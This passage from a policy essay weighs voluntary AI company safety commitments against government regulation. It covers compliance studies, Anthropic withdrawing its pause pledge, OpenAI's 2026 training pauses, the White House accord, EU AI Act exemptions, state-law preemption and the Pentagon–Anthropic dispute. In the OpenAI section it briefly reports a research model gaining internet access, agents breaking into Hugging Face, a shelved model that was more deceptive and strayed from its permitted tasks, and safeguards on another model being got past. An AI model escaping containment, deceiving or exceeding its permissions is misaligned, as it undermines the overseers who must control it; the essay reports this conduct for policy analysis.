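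A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards before release. For biological risks, these include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous answers, banning suspicious accounts, and protecting the weights from theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during development as well for models that reached a higher threshold, "critical".

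Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided, and the board could overrule them. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below their threshold, which is the nearest thing in a safety framework to a red line.

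A company can make exceptions to its own framework without outside approval. Its leaders can decide that weak test results do not show a dangerous capability, or that an imperfect safeguard is sufficient. They can also rewrite the framework, although the Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes publicly. OpenAI's 2025 version described one exception in advance, which made its limit depend partly on what its least careful competitor did. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its own requirements, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

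OpenAI has since made its procedure stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it now requires safety cases (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The reviewers still work within OpenAI's own rules.

### What studies of compliance have found

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight commitments, including to test models before release and protect their weights. Apple joined in 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

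Wang and colleagues checked how well all 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses, and whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each question where its own documents provided enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

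OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. Security is the clearest example, since companies have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies barely develop models and had few weights to protect, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On the other hand, a company could earn a point by describing a programme that worked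 badly.

High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI would probably have tested its models for dangerous abilities without a promise to the White House, so its 83% score does not show how much the promise changed. The first seven signatories agreed to cover only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and many terms were too vague to establish what would count as compliance. The White House had set up no system to monitor the companies or inform the public. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing.

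The Seoul commitments were more specific, and many signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised. Writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford listed new or updated frameworks from companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he concluded that such promises were a better starting point than they might seem, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

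In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries to grade the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices found in all 12 would still have reached only 52%. Companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so those companies could continue without breaking a commitment to pause. The study measured the quality of the commitments, not whether companies kept them.

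### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made an unusually strong promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, even if its rivals did not pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It argued in the new version of its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training at Anthropic would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments did not make sense when competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic promised in the new policy to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the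 race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

Supporters of state limits make the same argument about collective action. In the payoff example, a lab that holds back alone gets the worst result, and here the lab's retreat might also leave the public with less careful developers. Anthropic could reasonably say that it had replaced a promise that would do no good with promises it could keep. But it knew about its competitors when it made the original promise, and a unilateral commitment is valuable because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. Under the new policy, the people who would lose out from a delay also decide whether the conditions for one have been met.

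In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the abandoned promise as one of their reasons. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The group counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

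The statement shows that breaking with an old promise can damage a company's reputation, as supporters of self-regulation would predict. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are dangerous. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have shared a single objection. METR, an independent evaluator, had tentatively agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, though mainly because of the models' limited abilities. The damage to Anthropic's reputation did not stop it from selling shares to the public the day after the statement appeared.

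### OpenAI's pauses and the model it did not release

OpenAI's conduct in the same year gives supporters of self-regulation their best evidence. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

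OpenAI changed its systems before resuming, although no statute required it to. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models search continually for ways out of their containment. It also built a central system that can cut off the output of models in a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to carry out. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a bad result in its own tests, which is how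 a safety framework should work.

The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new flagship. That is a significant delay in an industry where companies release major models every few weeks, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

OpenAI was also slower to act before its problems became public. Duball reports that The New York Times saw company emails suggesting OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had pressed for faster testing of models, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI's restraint in the autumn may have been sincere, but by the time of the pauses an embarrassing public failure and a growing number of lawsuits had given it other reasons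 to change course.

Cases like these also give an incomplete picture. The public hears about a pause when a company announces it or a journalist finds out. If another developer had a similar test result in 2026 and released its model anyway, outsiders might have no way of knowing.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was still paused, the White House and six companies agreed on a common set of voluntary controls. Duball calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the document Trump published is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord is not only about machines that surpass humans.

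The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments and finished among the top six in the study by Wang and colleagues. The accord did add xAI, one of the developers that had not signed in 2023.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, which companies should apply to frontier models:

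- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
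- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how large companies check their accounts, with managers, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee each looking for errors the others missed. It could help in a case like OpenAI's. If executives ignore staff warnings that a test is unsafe, the board committee should hear about it from somebody else.

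The September text gave no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the sixth signatory.

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own | 31 December 2026 |
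| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines address some of the criticism of the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31. They are less useful for judging results. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no date for finishing the audit, and the company need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The accord also sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop. Companies agree to watch for dangerous capabilities and fix problems, but they decide what counts as a problem and how much risk is acceptable.

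The accord states no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The omission matters because a deception charge is one way to act against a company that claims to keep a promise while breaking it. Such a charge would not apply to a company that openly withdraws, and the accord provides no way to hold that company to its word.

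Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He described it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Other commentators were more critical. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology, asked who would audit the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is still a good one. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer an undemanding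 one, and the field is so new that few customers or investors could tell a rigorous audit from a weak one.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Supporters of self-regulation would consider this the right order, because companies would discover which audits catch real problems and legislators could then require those audits. The danger is that the accord becomes a reason to delay legislation. Trump continued to oppose a federal law, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

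### When companies have kept their limits

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks and dealt with dangers that had already harmed the company or might soon do so. An agent that escapes its test environment can attack its developer's own computers as easily as a stranger's, so the developer has selfish reasons to stop and fix the fault even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's promise was more demanding, because a pause might have lasted years and would mostly have benefited the public, if it helped anyone while other companies continued. Anthropic gave up the promise before a case arose in which it would have had to stop.

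Companies also seem to keep their promises more often when outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, and many signatories of the Seoul commitments published one by the deadline. Hardly anyone outside a company can check how well it protects its model weights, the area where Wang and colleagues found the least evidence of compliance. Secrecy explains some of that difference. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members fit the same pattern, because these companies are well known and have reputations to protect, but they can also afford staff to write safety reports.

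Voluntary restraint is hard to separate from fear of the government. Before OpenAI's first pause, federal officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models and OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and several states had passed laws on frontier AI. A company in that position may hold back a risky model partly to avoid stricter rules. Defenders of self-regulation can accept this, since many want the state to stay in the background and step in when companies fail. The Atlantic Council takes a similar view of the accord. But if OpenAI acted partly to avoid stricter rules, its restraint is poor evidence of what companies would do without the threat of regulation.

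A company's limit is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company most, because the people who can change the limit also gain from changing it. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law allows such changes. If the EU's AI Office had made the promise binding, Anthropic could not have withdrawn it on its own.

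## The case that governments follow their own interests in AI

A company that can rewrite its own limits has a conflict of interest, but critics of state regulation argue that governments have conflicts too, and that these do more damage because nobody can opt out of a law. The officials who would set limits on AI want to win elections, speed up economic growth, give their armed forces an advantage and control what the public learns about them, and AI can help with all of these. They can also use their regulatory power to favour allies, punish critics or exempt the state's own systems.

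Public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians and civil servants as people with aims of their own, explains why good intentions don't stop governments from following their own interests. Suppose a weaker rule on AI would save one company $100 million and cost each of 200 million people $1. The public would lose twice as much as the company gained, but the company would hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone would write to a legislator over a dollar. Officials don't need to be corrupt to favor some interests over others. An interior minister who sincerely believes that facial recognition catches terrorists will try to keep it legal for the police, and will hear from police chiefs far more often than from people it has wrongly identified.

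If the critics are right, governments will be worst at setting the limits citizens most need, because the state is the most likely user of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. And if a legislature creates a power to stop bioweapons, a president could use it against a company for some other reason.

### Capture, informal pressure and self-exemption

Regulatory capture can begin while lawmakers are still writing the rules. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors about the AI Act. In November 2023 the French delegation warned that, unless the Act permitted wider use of AI, companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". France is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's leading developers. The final Act lets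 a company assess for itself whether its product is high-risk, and so whether some of the stricter requirements apply. An internal paper by the European Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". The documents don't prove that companies dictated the clause, but they show that governments feared losing companies, and a government with that fear may give an industry what it wants without being asked.

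A government can also get what it wants from companies without issuing an order, if they know what it could do to them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies would share their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality, so it had to suspend both models for everyone. Fable 5 remained suspended for 19 days.

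That was a formal order, but a request was enough when officials wanted OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and called such a programme voluntary in name only. Weeks later, a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, complained that the government had not officially explained why it imposed or lifted the restrictions.

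A senior administration official, speaking anonymously to Politico, described the Fable 5 order as a last resort and said the government had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also cannot always describe a security flaw in public without helping attackers. But the government disclosed no specific threat, and Anthropic said other available models could do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic in an open letter.

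Lawmakers can exempt the state from limits they set for everyone else. The AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Londoño's case for limits on the government

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit frontier developers, while the government's power to punish those developers has few clear limits. Londoño considers limits on the government "equally as urgent", partly because of free speech. A language model produces text, so an official who can suspend the model can influence what it tells people. A president who disliked a model's answers about an election could take it offline and cite a security flaw as the reason.

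*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) compares the administration's scheme with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, because an agency that decides which models are safe invites capture and political favouritism. But he thinks the White House has created something possibly worse. A licensing agency must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and Congress defines its powers.

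Anthropic had none of these protections. No public standard said what made a model dangerous, and the industry had no warning that the government might use export controls in this way. Officials relied on verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. Londoño concludes that the voluntary scheme is "a licensing system in disguise", because a company that refuses the tests can expect retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took much the same view in June. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes two policy analysts, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who argued that even readers who disagree with Anthropic's views on regulation should object to the intervention. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De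 Facto AI* that the administration had still not released its framework to the public in October.

These events do not justify distrust of every state limit. The administration acted without a statute on frontier AI, which gave it more freedom to act as it liked. Londoño draws the same conclusion and wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and puts regulators under oversight. The Atlantic Council piece suggests that such a law could require officials to publish the criteria for restricting a model and to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. A red line can also help, because a law that names a forbidden act leaves less room for favouritism than a power to decide whether a model is "safe".

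Whether the two kinds of limit are equally urgent depends on how one weighs a catastrophe caused by a model against the slower damage done by a government that controls what models may say. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the Fable 5 shutdown don't settle the question, because both were small compared with those harms.

### How European governments exempted themselves

The AI Act's national security exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A private company that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service is therefore exempt too. An earlier proposal would have let only the military conduct such surveillance. France wanted to exempt any authority acting for national security, and told the other governments in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained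 at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France's position.

The police also kept considerable freedom under four of the Act's bans. The table is based on minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained and on the bans' wording as Mishcon de Reya gives it.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | What police may still do | Who pressed for police powers |
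|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Police use, as a general rule | Use it where strictly necessary, for instance to find abduction victims or investigate 16 listed kinds of crime | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list; Greece wanted to leave out prisons and borders |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinion | Categorise biometric data for law enforcement | France |
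| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education | Use it in policing and at borders | France; Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted wider bans |
| Predicting crime | Predictions based on profiling alone | Use predictive systems under human oversight | Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland |

Police officers also lobbied over the AI Act. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal body set up by senior police officers from EU countries. According to a document Statewatch obtained, the board's lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including its rules on biometrics. The Council represents the member governments, so police forces helped shape the limits on their own work, mostly out of public view. The Act also exempts the EU's own large policing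 and migration databases until 2030.

Other laws still apply where the AI Act does not. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that national security exempts only purely governmental activity from EU law, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). If an intelligence service uses data that a phone company collected, data protection law still applies, and so does the European Convention on Human Rights. A system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement must comply with the AI Act too. *Prohibited AI Practices* reports that before using live facial recognition, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a court or independent authority, though in an emergency they may apply for permission up to 24 hours later. The Commission's guidelines call for reading the Act's exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines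 on Prohibited AI Practices*. For reasons like these, Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little effect in practice.

Police conduct since then gives less cause for confidence. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* describes an investigation that found French officers photographing people during identity checks and matching their faces against a criminal records database, which French law does not allow. Hungary used facial recognition against people who took part in banned Pride events, according to Tech Policy Press, and rights groups urged the Commission to act on a possible breach of the AI Act. Hungary had not invoked the Act's national security exclusion. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually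 begins after somebody's rights have been violated, and that the people affected often lack the means or the trust to complain.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission said the new timetable would help get technical standards and other support in place before the rules applied. The Council gave broader reasons, including legal certainty and a more competitive Europe, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

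The Commission's reason is valid but limited. A company cannot easily show that its software is accurate and robust enough if nobody has agreed how to measure either. The legislators also set fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late, unless the legislators delay them again.

The delay still suits governments. It spares European companies an expense while they compete with American and Chinese ones. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes that it also covers systems used in law enforcement and border management, so police and border agencies gain 16 months before they have to use systems that meet the new requirements. But private employers gain the same 16 months, so the delay does not favour the state in particular. The regulation that introduced the delay also banned nudification apps and gave companies less time to start marking AI-generated content.

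### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption point out that a developer usually releases one model nationwide, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal statute. This is a respectable case for replacing state rules with federal ones, but it is weaker as a case for removing state rules when Congress has passed nothing to replace them.

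In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were trying again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

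In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the question.

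The pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits were not the only possible cause.

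Congress has been moving towards protecting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. But on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

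None of this had become law by early December. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that preemption needs the votes of several Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans would probably have to accept some federal regulation in return. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a presidential veto.

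The administration's actions fit the self-interest argument well. It attacked state laws as burdensome, although those laws were public and companies could challenge them in court. In the same months, it took Fable 5 offline under criteria that nobody outside the government had seen.

### What the industry's money bought

AI investors and executives have spent heavily on the fight over state AI laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

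AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general election race, and the candidate lost.

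The industry had already become cautious. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how much the public disliked AI. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results are only one measure of influence, because donors may also want access to whoever wins. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal recipients, including the industry's own super PACs, and lists $42 million of it under Donald Trump. Trump shares Leading the Future's aim of overriding state laws. The donors may have persuaded him or rewarded him for already agreeing with them, and contribution totals cannot show which. It is also harder for an industry to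 capture a government when its leading companies are funding opposing campaigns.

### What China's rules protect

China's example helps separate what a state contributes to AI regulation from what a democracy contributes. The Communist Party faces no competitive elections and controls the courts, yet China has regulated AI more extensively than the US Congress has. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* cites China's rules in arguing that global governance need not begin with American ones.

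Many of China's AI rules protect ordinary people. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid unfair price discrimination, and protect delivery workers whose orders and pay depend on an algorithm. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. A company that offers tools for editing people's faces or voices must tell users to get those people's consent, and must label content that could mislead the public. The generative AI rules of August 2023 require providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

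Other requirements protect the Party. The 2022 regulations tell platforms to promote "mainstream values". The 2023 rules demand socialist core values and require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after release. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety, which turned registration into a licence. A single review can therefore serve both safety and censorship.

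China's 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public, so they do not restrict a system that the police build for their own use. Chinese and European officials behaved alike in this respect, but people in Europe can do more about it. European journalists published France's negotiating position, rights groups can press the Commission to act against Hungary, and a court can rule against a ministry. An autocracy can protect consumers from companies, sometimes quite well, but it gives them no comparable protection from the state.

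The James Madison Institute warns that White House vetting could lead to something like the Chinese system, because a government that can block a developer's revenue can demand concessions. The known concessions in the Fable 5 case concerned security. According to the Atlantic Council piece, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. There is no public evidence that officials demanded changes to the models' political content, although the two sides negotiated in private.

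### How far democratic checks answer the argument

Defenders of public oversight can accept most of this history. They can want binding limits on AI without approving of every use of state power, just as a person can want a police force and still object to unlawful searches. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst (*AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, 2026). The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps congressional power to overrule the decision.

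Supporters of government regulation reply that a democracy gives people several ways to stop an official. Voters can remove a president, judges can strike down an order, legislators can refuse a request, and a state government can act when the federal government will not. Companies also face lawsuits and market pressure, but when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, no voter or legislator could restore it.

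Federalism has the best record so far. After Trump's order against state AI laws, Illinois still passed its audit requirement and California's SB 53 stayed in force, though Colorado retreated. Congress refused to override the states but also failed to limit the president's power over AI companies. Voters gave the House to the party less friendly to preemption, though the election involved many other issues, and Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. In a February 2026 Pew report cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

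Courts have not kept pace with events. The Commerce Department lifted the Fable 5 restrictions after 19 days of negotiation, while litigation over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was still under way. In Europe, the 2020 judgment gives opponents of the national security exclusion a strong argument, but the court can apply that judgment only after someone brings a case.

On this evidence, the reply works against measures that governments take openly, such as an executive order that a state can defy and a judge can review. It works much less well against a private request to a company or a surveillance system that an intelligence service keeps secret. That weakness may soon matter more. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the government will not tolerate a future in which bad-faith actors obtain highly capable models, which suggests that officials will seek more control over developers.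 The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes forbidding the executive branch to use certain kinds of AI in designated high-risk areas until Congress has approved a detailed plan. That would put a red line on the state itself, but Congress could enforce it only if it learned of deployments that the executive branch wanted to hide.

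## Whether a company may refuse an elected government: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies a government can limit the state through its contract. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, included such limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every business that works with the military. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

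Both sides claimed to be defending democracy, and the public argument often treated four separate questions as one: whether a company may decline to sell to the government, whether it may sell with conditions, whether the state may punish it for refusing, and who should write the law on the disputed uses. An answer to one need not settle the others, so somebody might think that Anthropic should not have set terms for the armed forces and also that the punishment was illegal.

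### From contract to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

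Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

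In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept its bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, turned the request into a general policy. In a memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

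Amodei explained the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job dependably and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and, more broadly, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency that lawfully buys phone location records could never have paid enough analysts to turn them into a profile of every person in a city, but a model might do it in an afternoon.

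Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

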